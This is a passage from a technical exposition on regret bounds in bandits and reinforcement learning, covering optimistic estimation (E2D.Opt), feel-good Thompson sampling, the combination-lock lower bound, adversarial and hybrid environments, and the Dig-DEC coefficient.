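Its worst value over all distributions μ on the class is o-dec_γ(𝓜). Foster and colleagues' algorithm, E2D.Opt, repeats three steps:

1. Compute μ_t from the past data with an optimistic estimator.
2. Find the distribution p_t that solves the min-max problem for μ_t.
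3. Draw π_t from p_t, play it, and add the reward and observation to the data.

The regret bound follows by adding and subtracting the estimated best value. In round t, expected regret equals

E_{M̂~μ_t} [ f^{M\*}(π_{M\*}) − f^{M̂}(π_{M̂}) ] + E_{π~p_t} E_{M̂~μ_t} [ f^{M̂}(π_{M̂}) − f^{M\*}(π) ]

Now subtract γ·D^π(M̂ ‖ M\*) inside the second expectation and add it to the first part. Since M\* is in the class and p_t solves the min-max problem, the second part is then at most o-dec_γ(𝓜). The first part is γ times the round's contribution to OptEst. Summing over rounds gives

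Reg ≤ o-dec_γ(𝓜) · T + γ · OptEst

In the example with 10,000 models, suppose that μ_t gives M⁺ no weight and the learner plays arm 1. This choice has a value of 1/2 in the plain problem, however large γ is, because the optimal value under M⁺ is 1 and playing arm 1 can't distinguish M⁺ from the other models. In the optimistic problem, its value is 0, and the regret of 1/2 is instead counted as the estimator's shortfall in each such round. So E2D.Opt leaves some of the exploration to the estimator, which has to give weight to models with high optimal values before the decision rule will test them. Whether this improves on plain Estimation-to-Decisions depends on the divergence.

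### Why the estimator must be random

An estimator for the plain algorithm can average the models into one. This does no harm under squared error, because the squared error of an average prediction is at most the average of the squared errors.

Averaging models, by contrast, can make the best value too low. Suppose that decision A pays 1 and B pays 0 under one model, that the second model reverses these rewards, and that both have weight 1/2. Both models in the class have the correct best value, 1. In the averaged model, each decision pays 1/2, so the best value falls short by 1/2. A model drawn at random from the two has no shortfall.

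If the estimator instead picked a single model from the class in each round, for example the one with the best score, an adversary who knows the rule could exploit it. Suppose there are 10,000 contexts and 10,000 models, and each model predicts an unusual reward in its own context, where all the other models agree. One noise-free observation in that context shows whether the model is right. The adversary works out which model the learner will pick and presents that model's context, so the learner can be wrong 9,999 times. A learner that draws at random from the models still possible is wrong only about 9 times in expectation, because the adversary can't predict the draw.

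### Posterior sampling as the decision rule

The proof of the regret bound works for any distribution p_t that keeps the value of the min-max problem small, even if p_t doesn't solve the problem exactly. The simplest candidate is to draw M̂ from μ_t and play π_{M̂}, which gives feel-good Thompson sampling.

For this choice, the value depends on how far a model overestimates *its own* best decision. Write e_M(π) = f^M(π) − f^{M\*}(π) for the error of model M at decision π, and let p be the distribution of π_M when M comes from μ. Zhang's *decoupling coefficient* is the smallest K such that, for every distribution μ,

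E_{M~μ} [ e_M(π_M) ] ≤ √( K · E_{π~p} E_{M~μ} [ e_M(π)² ] )

On the left, the same draw determines both the decision and the model that predicts its reward, while on the right the two come from separate draws. The right side contains the error that the estimator controls, and K measures how much larger the error on the left can be.

With A actions, K is at most A. The left side is the sum over actions a of the average of e_M(a) over the models whose best action is a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each term is at most √(p(a)·E_M[e_M(a)²]). Applying it again to the sum of these A terms gives the factor √A. If the errors are linear in d features of the decision, a similar argument gives K ≤ d. In a contextual bandit, the coefficients may depend on the context in any way, for example through a neural network.

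Let V be the expected squared error on the right. Since √(KV) is at most γV + K/(4γ), posterior sampling keeps the optimistic min-max value at or below K/(4γ). For contextual bandits with A actions, the regret bound becomes AT/(4γ) + γ·OptEst. With a suitable γ, this is of order √(A·T·log|𝓕|), which matches SquareCB. The contexts can again arrive in any order.

Foster and Rakhlin also use posterior sampling to derive the bound A/(4γ) for the *plain* DEC in bandits with squared error. In their argument, the models come from a prior that an adversary chooses and the learner knows. A minimax theorem then guarantees that some distribution over decisions does equally well against a fixed unknown model, but it doesn't show that posterior sampling from the learner's own beliefs produces that distribution. With optimistic estimation, the learner can sample from μ_t directly.

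These guarantees assume that the learner can sample from the exact weights. A later benchmark study, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, notes that approximations are common in large-scale and neural problems. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* extends the decoupling coefficient to obtain regret bounds that depend on the reward variance.

### Sampling value functions in reinforcement learning

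The linear argument also works for bilinear classes. There, the estimator needs only a distribution over Q-functions, not over full models. For problems in which the Bellman residual itself has the bilinear structure, the divergence is the squared average residual:

D^π(Q ‖ M) = Σ_h ( E^{M,π} [ Res_h(Q) ] )²

where Res_h(Q) is the Bellman residual of Q at step h, and the average is over trajectories of policy π in model M.

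Q overestimates the value of its own policy by a sum of H average residuals, each an inner product of d-dimensional vectors. Applying the linear bound at every step shows that, if estimation is on-policy, sampling from μ_t keeps the optimistic min-max value at or below Hd/(4γ).

If estimation requires different actions, the learner can take them with a small probability α by switching to the estimation policy at a random step. This adds at most α to the regret in a round. Each step then produces the required data with probability α/H, so the bound becomes α + H²d/(4γα). Choosing the best α gives √(H²d/γ), the order that Foster and colleagues prove for this case.

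A single trajectory is not enough to estimate this divergence, because of the same next-state noise that GOLF has to correct for. The learner therefore runs a batch of n episodes with the same p_t, averages the residuals, squares the averages, and then updates the weights. The estimation term in the regret bound gains a factor of n, although its sum now runs over T/n batches.

Dann, Mohri and colleagues had already combined optimistic weights with posterior sampling over value functions in *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Foster and colleagues point out that this earlier work doesn't provide online estimation guarantees, which E2D.Opt requires.

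### The generalized eluder coefficient

The decoupling coefficient concerns a single round. Zhong and colleagues' *generalized eluder coefficient* instead asks whether models that fit past data also predict well at the next decision. As *A Note on Recent Advances in RL with General Function Approximation* presents it, leaving out lower-order terms, it is the smallest d such that, for every sequence of models M_1, …, M_T with best decisions π_1, …, π_T,

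Σ_t [ f^{M_t}(π_t) − f^{M\*}(π_t) ] ≤ √( d · Σ_t Σ_{i<t} err_i(M_t) )

Here err_i(M_t) is the expected error of M_t on the kind of data the learner collected in round i. The learner may collect these data with a separate exploration policy.

The matching sampling algorithm applies the bonus only once, as part of the prior, with a weight w:

μ_t(M) ∝ exp( w · f^M(π_M) − Loss_t(M) )

Exponential weights guarantee that the expected value of w·(f^{M\*}(π_{M\*}) − f^M(π_M)) + Loss_t(M) − Loss_t(M\*) is at most log|𝓜|. With a suitable loss, such as the negative log-likelihood, the difference in losses tracks the error on past data. Let S be the sum of these errors over all rounds. Since √(dS) ≤ S/w + dw/4, the regret is of order (T/w)·log|𝓜| + dw. Choosing w of order √(T·log|𝓜|/d) balances the two terms.

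The same coefficient also bounds regret for an optimistic decision rule over a confidence set, so both kinds of optimism work when it is small. It shares some limits of the eluder dimension. In the contextual bandit with 10,000 contexts, let M_i be the function that is wrong only at the i-th context. When that context arrives, M_i has zero error on past data but overestimates the bad action by 1. No small d can satisfy the inequality for such a sequence, although the decoupling coefficient of the same problem is at most 2 because there are two actions.

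A small optimistic DEC requires only that for every μ, *some* distribution over decisions balances regret against information. Posterior sampling is one candidate, so a small decoupling coefficient guarantees a small optimistic DEC under squared error. The converse is false, as the decision tree shows under Hellinger distance.

### Keeping a deliberate decision rule

E2D.Opt can play decisions that are not optimal under any model, so it avoids some of the failures of the optimistic decision rule, such as the one in the cheating code example. Suppose the noiseless version has ten cheating arms and 1,024 ordinary arms, the best ordinary arm has reward 1 and the other ordinary arms have reward 1/2, and μ_t is uniform over the possible best arms. With γ = 500, posterior sampling gives a min-max value of about 0.26, because a random ordinary arm rarely distinguishes two models.

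Suppose we move 4 per cent of the probability to the cheating arms, divided equally. This adds at most 0.04 to the expected regret. Any two models differ in at least one digit, and the squared error between them on the corresponding cheating arm is 1/4. The information term is therefore at least 500 × 0.004 × 1/4 = 1/2 for every wrong model, enough to offset the loss of 1/2 from playing the wrong ordinary arm. The value is therefore at most 0.04, and the distribution E2D.Opt computes can't do worse.

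## Why optimistic estimation helps only with asymmetric error measures

In the two-armed example with 10,000 models, posterior sampling needed the bonus for high value to try arm 2 early enough, but plain Estimation-to-Decisions does not. Its estimated value for arm 2 is at most 1/2 below that for arm 1, so with γ ≈ 47, inverse gap weighting gives arm 2 a probability of at least 1/49. The learner therefore tries arm 2 within about 49 rounds on average. The min-max problem maximizes over every model in the class, including M⁺, so the decision rule guards against M⁺ even while the estimator gives it almost no weight.

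Foster and colleagues proved that, for squared error and Hellinger distance, optimistic estimation improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor if the learner chooses its decisions by solving the min-max problem. With the error measures used in value-based reinforcement learning, the improvement can be exponential in the horizon. The difference depends on whether the error measure is symmetric between the estimated model and the true model.

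### Swapping the two arguments

The comparison needs a version of the DEC for random estimates without a bonus, which Foster and colleagues introduced in their original paper on the DEC:

rand-dec_γ^D(𝓜, μ) = min_p max_{M∈𝓜} E_{π~p} [ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − γ · E_{M̂~μ} D^π(M̂ ‖ M) ]

As before, rand-dec_γ^D(𝓜) is the largest value over all distributions μ on the class. The optimistic DEC differs only in its first term, which is the best value under the estimate M̂ rather than M.

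Let D̃ be the *swapped divergence*, D̃^π(M̂ ‖ M) = D^π(M ‖ M̂). Suppose also that the divergence controls errors in mean reward, so that (f^{M̂}(π) − f^M(π))² ≤ L²·D^π(M̂ ‖ M) for some constant L. Then

rand-dec_{3γ/2}^{D̃}(𝓜) − L²/(2γ) ≤ o-dec_γ^D(𝓜) ≤ rand-dec_{γ/2}^{D̃}(𝓜) + L²/(2γ)

The optimistic DEC equals the randomized DEC with the divergence's arguments swapped, up to constant factors in γ and an additive term of order 1/γ.

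To prove the upper bound, start from the expression inside the optimistic DEC:

f^{M̂}(π_{M̂}) − f^M(π) − γ·D^π(M̂ ‖ M)

The assumption on L implies that f^{M̂}(π) exceeds f^M(π) by at most L√D, which is at most (γ/2)·D + L²/(2γ). Replacing f^M(π) by f^{M̂}(π) therefore costs half of the information term and the additive constant. What remains is

f^{M̂}(π_{M̂}) − f^{M̂}(π) − (γ/2)·D^π(M̂ ‖ M)

The first two terms are now the regret of π *under the estimate* M̂, and M appears only in the divergence, so the estimate and the unknown true model have exchanged roles.

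The order of moves must still be changed. In the optimistic DEC, the distribution μ of M̂ comes first, then the learner's p, then M. In the swapped problem, the distribution of M must come first, then p, then M̂. By the minimax theorem, a learner facing a fixed μ does equally well whether it chooses p before or after the adversary commits to a distribution over M, so both distributions can come before p. Letting the adversary choose M̂ after p then gives the required order and can only raise the value. The lower bound follows from the same steps with the inequality reversed.

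A learner would therefore not need the bonus if its estimator had a small *swapped* estimation error, the sum of D^{π_t}(M\* ‖ M̂_t) over the rounds. It could run the randomized version of Estimation-to-Decisions and obtain the same type of guarantee. For a symmetric divergence, the swapped error equals the ordinary error, which standard estimators already control.

### Random estimates under a triangle-type inequality

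Optimistic estimators have to be random, so random estimates might still have an advantage over the single averaged model that plain Estimation-to-Decisions uses. Foster and colleagues ruled this out for any bounded divergence that satisfies

D^π(M ‖ M′) ≤ C · ( D^π(M̂ ‖ M) + D^π(M̂ ‖ M′) )

for all models M, M′ and M̂. Squared distances satisfy it with C = 2. For example, if M, M̂ and M′ assign mean rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to a decision, the squared error between M and M′ is 0.16, which is exactly twice the sum of the other two squared errors, 0.04 each.

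Under this condition, the ordinary DEC at γ is at most the randomized DEC at γ/(2C), for any single model M̂ used as the estimate. In the proof, the adversary again goes first and chooses a distribution μ over true models. If M and M′ are drawn independently from μ, the inequality implies that their average divergence is at most 2C times the average divergence between M̂ and M. The learner therefore gets at least 1/(2C) times as much information relative to M̂ as it would if μ itself were the random estimate.

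*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) uses the triangle inequality for Hellinger distance in the same way, also changing γ to γ/4. Conversely, the randomized DEC is never larger than the ordinary DEC when the divergence is convex in the estimate, because the learner can average the models.

### No statistical gain under Hellinger distance

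For rewards in [0,1], squared Hellinger distance is symmetric and satisfies both conditions, with L = 1 and C = 2. Combining the two results gives

o-dec_{2γ}(𝓜) − 1/γ ≤ max over M̂ of dec_γ(𝓜, M̂) ≤ o-dec_{γ/6}(𝓜) + 3/γ

If the optimistic DEC of a class is 10/γ, then the ordinary DEC is at most 63/γ. With the same estimation error and the best γ for each, the regret bound without optimism is at most √6.3 ≈ 2.5 times the bound with it.

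The bonus also adds a term to the estimation error. For bandits with squared error, this term raises the regret bound by about 300 for 10,000 functions and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Foster and colleagues similarly conclude that a version of Estimation-to-Decisions by Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), which uses random estimates and Hellinger distance without a bonus, has no better guarantees than the plain algorithm, beyond constants.

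These results compare learners that solve the min-max problem, so they don't apply to posterior sampling. Posterior sampling benefited from the bonus under squared error because its decision rule doesn't guard against models with little weight.

It is also unclear whether random estimates make computation easier. Plain Estimation-to-Decisions works with an averaged model that usually lies outside the class. A mixture of two Markov decision processes, for instance, is generally not a Markov decision process. With random estimates, the learner deals only with members of the class, and Foster and colleagues note that this might make the min-max problem easier to solve. They knew of no example where it does, and for most classes of interest even storing a distribution over all the models takes too much memory.

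### Bellman errors as estimation targets

Value-based methods use a different kind of divergence. For bilinear classes, it is the squared average residual that served for sampling value functions, with the class's own error measure ℓ_h where this differs from the Bellman residual. This is the *bilinear divergence*, D_bi. Under Bellman completeness, Foster and colleagues use the *squared Bellman error*

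D_sbe^π(Q ‖ M) = Σ_h E^{M,π}[ ( Q_h(s_h,a_h) − (𝒯^M Q)_h(s_h,a_h) )² ]

where 𝒯^M Q is the backup of Q in model M. The first averages before squaring and the second squares before averaging. If Q is too high by 0.2 in half of the visited states and too low by 0.2 in the other half, that step adds nothing to the bilinear divergence but 0.04 to the squared Bellman error.

In both cases, the first argument is a candidate value function and the second is the model whose dynamics are used to test it. Because the data come from the true dynamics, the learner can estimate D^π(Q ‖ M\*) for every candidate Q without modelling transitions. The estimation error then scales with log|𝒬|.

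The regret depends on the estimation error. For the bilinear divergence and batches of n episodes, Foster and colleagues' on-policy regret bound has terms of order T/γ, γT/n and √(nT), ignoring other factors. With n = √T and γ = T^{1/4}, all three are of order T^{3/4}. In the off-policy case, the first term becomes T/√γ, and the best γ with the same n gives T^{5/6}.

The earlier estimator squares each batch's noisy average, which in expectation overestimates the square of the true average by the noise variance divided by the batch size n. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, remove this bias by splitting each batch in two and multiplying the averages of the halves. Their regret bounds are of order T^{2/3} on-policy and T^{7/9} off-policy.

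For the squared Bellman error, Foster and colleagues adapt an estimator by Agarwal and Zhang with two levels of weights. For each candidate Q, the inner weights favour functions that predict Q's backup well. The outer weights penalize Q only for how much its error exceeds that of these functions, which removes the noise from random next states. Their estimator gives regret of order T^{2/3}, and Liu and colleagues refined it to reach √T, the rate GOLF already had.

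### Why nobody estimates the swapped error

For the bilinear divergence, the swapped error in round t is

D_bi^{π_t}(Q\* ‖ M̂_t) = Σ_h ( E^{M̂_t,π_t}[ ℓ_h(Q\*; o_h) ] )²

This error evaluates the *true* value function under the *estimated* dynamics. The learner doesn't know Q\*, and its data don't come from M̂_t. The error would also require M̂_t to be a full model of the transitions, a requirement that value-based learning is meant to avoid. Foster and colleagues knew of no algorithm that keeps this error small.

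The equivalence theorem also needs more care here than for Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues state that the bilinear divergence satisfies the condition on mean rewards with L of order H, but no L works when two models share an optimal Q-function and give the same policy different mean rewards. Suppose the first action leads to state x in one model and to state y in the other. In x, one of the two available actions gives reward 1 and the other gives 0, while in y both give 1. The optimal Q-functions are identical, so the divergence is 0 in both directions, yet a policy that always follows the first action with the one that gives 0 in x has mean reward 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. The theorem therefore covers only value-based classes without such pairs, but the next result doesn't rely on it.

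### The combination lock

The remaining alternative is to estimate the unswapped divergence without a bonus and run plain Estimation-to-Decisions. Foster and colleagues showed that this fails even with two states and two actions.

The learner starts in a state called "on track". A code a = (a_1, …, a_H) specifies the right action at each step. The right action keeps the learner on track, and a wrong one sends it to a "failed" state for the rest of the episode. Taking the right action at the last step while on track gives a reward of Δ, and all other rewards are zero. There are 2^H possible codes.

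Unlike in the earlier lock, the learner can see its state, so each failed episode reveals the first wrong action. A learner that uses this information fails at most H times.

Now suppose that the estimate is the function Q̂ = 0, which predicts no reward anywhere, and that M_a is the true model. Two quantities matter for a policy π:

- Its regret is Δ times the probability that it *doesn't* enter the whole code.
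- The squared Bellman error of Q̂ is Δ² times the probability that it *does*.

The second holds because a wrong action leads from one state with predicted value 0 to another, and the reward is 0, as predicted. Only the final reward is inconsistent with Q̂.

The maximum over codes is at least the average over codes. If the code is uniformly random, any policy enters it with probability 2^{−H}, so its average regret is at least Δ/2 and its average squared Bellman error is Δ²/2^H. Therefore

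dec_γ(𝓜, Q̂) ≥ Δ/2 − γΔ²/2^H

The same lower bound holds for the bilinear divergence with Bellman residuals, because this divergence is never larger than the squared Bellman error. Randomizing the estimate doesn't help either, since the distribution may put all its weight on Q̂.

For H = 20, γ = 1,000 and Δ = 1, the lower bound is 0.5 − 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.499. The optimistic DEC is at most Hd/(4γ), as for other on-policy bilinear classes. With two states and two actions, d is at most 4, so this is H/γ = 0.02. The table gives both bounds for γ = 1,000, with the Δ between 0 and 1 that makes the lower bound largest:

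| H | Ordinary DEC is at least | Optimistic DEC is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| 15 | 0.469 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.499 | 0.020 |

Increasing γ doesn't fix the plain algorithm. For H = 20, the lower bound falls to 0.02 only when γ is about 3.3 million. The regret bound also includes γ times the total estimation error, so it would exceed 3 million even if that error were only 1.

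Swapping the arguments changes the calculation. Let M₀ be a model without rewards in which every first action leads to the failed state, and let Q_a be the optimal Q-function of the lock with code a. Under M₀, Q_a is wrong by Δ as soon as the learner takes the first action of the code. A random sequence of actions exposes this error half the time, whereas it exposes the error of Q̂ under M_a about once in a million episodes. If M₀ is the estimate in the swapped problem, random play has a value of at most Δ − γΔ²/2 against any lock, which is never more than 1/(2γ), or 0.0005.

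### What the bonus changes

Suppose the class contains only the locks and M₀, and the estimator keeps returning Q̂ = 0. This estimate produces no observed error until the learner enters the correct code. For this estimate, the solution to the ordinary min-max problem gives every code the same probability. The learner therefore tries random codes and needs about a million episodes on average to find the right one. Each failed trajectory reveals a wrong action, but the Bellman error of Q̂ doesn't reflect this information. An estimator that spread its weight over all the functions that fit the data might avoid this problem, but the guarantee has to hold for every estimator with a small error.

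In the optimistic problem, the decision rule only has to match the best value under the same estimate Q̂, which is 0. The missing reward is instead added to the estimator's error, as in the two-armed example, and here it adds Δ/γ per episode. With Δ = 1 and γ = 1,000, that is 0.001 per episode, or 100 over 100,000 episodes. The logarithm of the number of codes is about 14, so an estimator whose optimistic error stays near that size can't keep returning Q̂. The bonus makes it shift weight to functions that predict a reward.

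Such functions are easy to test. Suppose the estimator selects Q_b for a wrong code b, and the learner enters b. At the first wrong action, Q_b predicts Δ, but the learner lands in a state with value 0, so the residual is Δ. The same episode rules out every other code that is wrong at or before that step. Each failure determines at least one more action, so 20 failures are enough to find a code of length 20.

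The same holds beyond the lock. The average Bellman residuals along the path of a function's own policy add up to the amount by which the function overestimates that policy's value. If it overestimates, it must therefore be wrong somewhere on that path, and the learner can detect the error by following the policy. But a function that underestimates the optimal value can be accurate everywhere its policy goes and wrong only in places the learner never visits.

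The lock shows that the plain DEC is too large for these divergences. A bonus is one remedy, and Liu and colleagues give another. They keep the unswapped divergence, drop the bonus, and penalize the adversary in their min-max problem for choosing models that are unlikely under the learner's current beliefs. The resulting coefficient exceeds the optimistic DEC by at most 1/γ.

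## Changing rewards and exploration without optimism

So far, a single unknown model has produced all the data. In many problems the rewards change while the learner is still learning. A delivery company's prices may shift from day to day, for instance, although the roads stay the same. To cover such cases without assuming any pattern, researchers let an adversary choose a model M_t from the class 𝓜 in every round, before the learner draws its decision. The learner then competes with the best *fixed* decision in hindsight:

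Reg = max over π\* of Σ_t E_{π_t~p_t} [ f^{M_t}(π\*) − f^{M_t}(π_t) ]

An optimistic decision rule fails here because it is predictable. With two arms, an adversary who knows the rule can give a reward of 0 to the arm the learner is about to play and 1 to the other. After T rounds, the learner has received no reward, but the two arms' total rewards sum to T, so one arm has a total of at least T/2. Optimistic estimation can avoid this failure by passing its estimates to a randomized decision rule, but the bonus then causes problems.

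### No single best value to overestimate

The bonus favours models with a high best value, and the regret proof compares that value with the true one, f^{M\*}(π_{M\*}). When rewards change between rounds, there is no single true best value. Suppose that decision A gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, B does the reverse, and C always gives 0.6. The best value in every round is 1, but the best fixed decision is C. Regret is therefore measured against 0.6, not the value of 1 that an optimistic estimator would favour.

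Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, found a way to redefine the bonus for value-based reinforcement learning when only the rewards change. A hypothesis is now a pair (π, F), where π is a policy and F gives the Q-values of π for *any* reward function R. Every policy needs its own F, since any of them could turn out to be the best one. Write F(R) for the predicted value of π under R. After each batch k of episodes, the learner updates the weights by

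μ_{k+1}(π, F) ∝ μ_k(π, F) · exp( κ · [ γ⁻¹·F(R_k) − Σ_h (average error of F at step h under R_k)² ] )

where R_k is the average reward function over the batch and κ is a learning rate. The bonus is now the value that the pair predicts under the rewards that occurred. Over many batches, it adds up to a prediction of what π would have earned.

Both terms require R_k at every state and action, including those the learner never visited. The algorithm therefore assumes *full-information feedback*, where the learner sees the whole reward function after each episode. With *bandit feedback*, it would see only the rewards it collects.

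The usual substitute is importance weighting, which divides an observed reward by the probability of observing it and records 0 for everything unobserved. The resulting estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If an action has a reward of 0.5 and the learner takes it 1 per cent of the time, the estimate is 50 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of about 5. In a decision process, the divisor is the probability of reaching a state and taking an action there, which depends on transitions the learner doesn't know. Liu, Wei and Zimmert left open the case of value-based learning with bandit feedback.

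### When the whole model can change

Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, worked out how much regret an unrestricted adversary can cause. Let co(𝓜) be the convex hull of the class, meaning the set of all mixtures of its models. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm has

Reg ≤ C · min over γ of { dec_γ(co(𝓜)) · T + γ · log(|Π|/δ) }

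where C is a constant and the DEC uses squared Hellinger distance. The second term counts decisions instead of models, because a learner that may meet each model only once can't estimate any of them. Their algorithm keeps exponential weights over decisions. In each round, it solves a min-max problem for both the sampling distribution and a reward estimator suited to the class.

The convex hull is unavoidable because an adversary can draw M_t independently from the same mixture in every round. The learner then faces one fixed model, the mixture itself, which may lie outside 𝓜. Foster and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound that nearly matches the upper bound. The lower bound lacks the log|Π| factor, counts only models whose best value is at most slightly above that of the estimate M̂ in the DEC, and applies to algorithms whose regret has reasonably light tails. They found the upper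 bound more surprising, since it means that an adversary who adapts to the learner can do little more harm than one who draws from a fixed mixture.

Many bandit classes, such as the class of all mean rewards on A arms and the linear class, already contain their own mixtures. The DECs of these two classes remain of order A/γ and d/γ respectively, so regret is of order √(AT log A) and √(dT log|Π|) even against an adversary.

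Decision processes are different, as the combination lock shows. Suppose the two states at each step are labeled 0 and 1, and the adversary flips a coin for every step of every episode to decide which label means "on track". Each episode is still an ordinary decision process with two states per step, but the labels now look like coin flips whatever the learner does, so a failed episode no longer reveals the first wrong action. With H = 20, the learner has to search about a million codes, which takes about 524,000 episodes on average, whereas with fixed labels it failed at most 20 times. The policy that enters the right code and ignores the labels earns the full reward in every episode, so every failure counts toward the learner's regret.

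Foster and colleagues prove that for finite decision processes, the DEC of the hull grows exponentially in min{S, H}, while the DEC of the class is a polynomial in S, A and H divided by γ. This exponential growth makes their regret bound exceed T for all but the smallest problems.

They also connect the hull to Russo and Van Roy's information ratio. If the ratio is replaced by the difference between regret and γ times the information gained about the best decision, its worst-case value matches dec_γ(co(𝓜)) up to a factor of 4 in γ. This worst-case value is the same for a class and its hull, so it can't reflect any advantage from a model that stays fixed. To get this advantage, a learner also has to gather information about the part of the environment that doesn't change.

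### Fixed transitions and adversarial rewards

In the *hybrid setting*, the adversary commits to one transition function P\* at the start and changes only the reward function R_t. The labels of the lock are part of the transitions, so they can no longer change. Mixing now affects only the rewards, and the set of possible reward functions usually contains its own mixtures already. In that case, Liu and colleagues proved that a model-based learner with bandit feedback can achieve

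E[Reg] ≤ dec_γ(𝓜) · T + γ · log(|Π|·|𝓟|)

Here 𝓟 is the set of candidate transition functions, and the DEC uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_z p(z)·log(p(z)/q(z)), instead of squared Hellinger distance. The first term is the same as for fixed rewards. In the second, the number of policies, |Π|, replaces the number of reward functions, because the learner estimates which policy will have been best instead of what the rewards are. log|Π| can be large, about 1,386 with 4 actions and 1,000 states. Under full-information feedback, a term that depends on log 4 ≈ 1.4 and the horizon replaces log|Π|.

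This algorithm uses no bonus for high value, so changing rewards do not by themselves make exploration much harder. The difficulty is specific to value-based learning, which relied on the bonus to avoid estimating transitions.

### Small problems where optimism still works

Optimistic methods succeed even with bandit feedback and adversarial rewards when there are few enough states to count visits to each. *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Efroni, Shani and colleagues, 2020) gives such a method for S states, A actions and unknown transitions, using costs instead of rewards. In each episode, the learner estimates the Q-function of its current policy, using a confidence set for the transitions and importance weighting for the costs. It then multiplies each action's probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the action's estimated Q-value.

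Over K episodes, the regret is of order √(S²AH⁴)·K^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, and ignoring constants, this bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 8 million episodes. UOB-REPS, an algorithm that Efroni and colleagues include in their comparison, improves the dependence on K to √K, and its bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 40,000 episodes.

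UOB-REPS also makes the importance weighting optimistic. Suppose the learner reaches a state and takes an action there with probability 0.15, but its confidence set includes probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2. When it observes a loss of 0.6, it divides by the largest plausible probability, 0.2, and records 3. The estimate averages 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, which is below the true loss, so the learner keeps trying the action until the confidence set shrinks.

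So adversarial rewards do not rule out optimism. These algorithms are optimistic about the transitions, which stay fixed, and pass the result to a randomized policy. But they need a confidence set for the transition probabilities of every state and action, which a value-based learner in a large problem does not have.

### Dig-DEC

In October 2025, Liu and colleagues solved the open problem with the *dual information gain DEC* or Dig-DEC, the coefficient mentioned earlier that uses two measures of information instead of the bonus. For fixed rewards, divide the models into groups φ that share an optimal Q-function, and therefore also a best policy and a best value. Let ρ be the learner's current distribution over groups, and let ν be the adversary's distribution over pairs of a model M and its best policy π\*. Then

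dig-dec_γ = max_ρ min_p max_ν E_{π~p} E_{(M,π\*)~ν} [ f^M(π\*) − f^M(π) − γ · E_{o~M(π)} KL( ν(·|π,o) ‖ ρ ) − γ · E_{φ~ρ} D^π(φ ‖ M) ]

The observation o includes the reward, and ν(·|π,o) is the posterior over groups after playing π and seeing o, with ν as the prior. The last term is one of the Bellman errors used for the optimistic DEC. The comparison is with the best value under M, as in the plain DEC.

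The KL term does two jobs, because it equals a sum:

E KL( ν(·|π,o) ‖ ρ ) = KL( ν ‖ ρ ) + E KL( ν(·|π,o) ‖ ν )

The first part is *regularization*, which penalizes the adversary for departing from the learner's beliefs. In the two-armed example with 10,000 models, M⁺ started with a weight of 1/10,000. Moving all the probability to M⁺ would raise the regret by at most 1/2 but incur a penalty of γ·log 10,000, which is about 430 for γ = 47. The adversary can therefore shift only a little probability towards M⁺.

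The second part is *information gain*, which is how much the observation is expected to reveal about the group. It depends on the full distribution of observations, whereas the Bellman errors depend only on averages.

Regularization alone is enough to match the optimistic DEC. In the proof, Liu and colleagues replace the best value under M by the best value under φ, which turns the objective into the optimistic one. On average, this changes the objective by the difference between the mean best value under ν and under ρ. Since values lie between 0 and 1, that difference is at most √(KL(ν ‖ ρ)/2), which is at most γ·KL(ν ‖ ρ) + 1/(8γ). Regularization cancels the first of these terms. Liu and colleagues state the result with a looser constant:

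dig-dec_γ ≤ o-dec_γ + 1/γ

The abstract describes Dig-DEC as "always no larger" than the optimistic DEC, but this omits an extra 1/γ term. The term rarely matters because the optimistic DEC is typically of order d/γ or larger.

Regularization also reproduces some of the bonus's effect. Suppose the learner plays only arm 1 in the two-armed example and takes the posterior of the adversary's distribution as its next beliefs. The distribution ν that maximizes regret minus γ·KL(ν ‖ ρ) multiplies each model's weight by exp(regret/γ). The weight of M⁺ relative to the others therefore grows by a factor of exp(1/(2·47)), or 1.1 per cent per round, the same rate as under feel-good Thompson sampling. The learner still shifts towards models in which more reward is available than it is getting, even though the formula contains no explicit optimism.

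### Why the rewards may change

The advantage over the bonus is that this shift comes from the min-max problem, which ranges over hypothetical rewards, so the learner doesn't have to estimate the actual ones. The version without the Bellman error shows this most clearly. Let V_t be the value of the min-max problem in round t, ν_t the adversary's worst-case distribution, and φ\* the true group. Because ν_t is a best response to p_t, moving its probability to the true model can't raise the objective to first order, and the curvature of the KL term adds a further loss. This gives

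expected regret in round t ≤ V_t + γ · E[ log ν_t(φ\*|π_t,o_t) − log ρ_t(φ\*) ]

If the learner sets ρ_{t+1} to the posterior ν_t(·|π_t,o_t), each logarithm cancels with one from the next round. With uniform initial beliefs over the set Φ of groups, the total is then at most log|Φ|. The argument holds only if the true group stays the same, but the model within it can change in every round.

Allowing the model to change can also make the problem look harder than it is. With fixed rewards, the true model never changes, but the bound still covers an adversary who switches between all models that share a value function. In the earlier paper, Liu and colleagues showed that this does little harm when Q\* and V\* are both linear in known features, where the coefficient is at most 4dH²/γ, but they could not show this for bilinear classes in general. The Bellman error in Dig-DEC makes it possible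 to handle these classes because the learner can measure it reliably when the dynamics stay fixed.

### Linear rewards with known features

In the hybrid setting, a group consists of one policy and all transition functions that give it the same Q-values under every reward function. Liu and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in d features known to the learner. For a delivery robot, the features might be parcels delivered, distance driven and energy used, and an adversary might choose each feature's weight in the reward every day.

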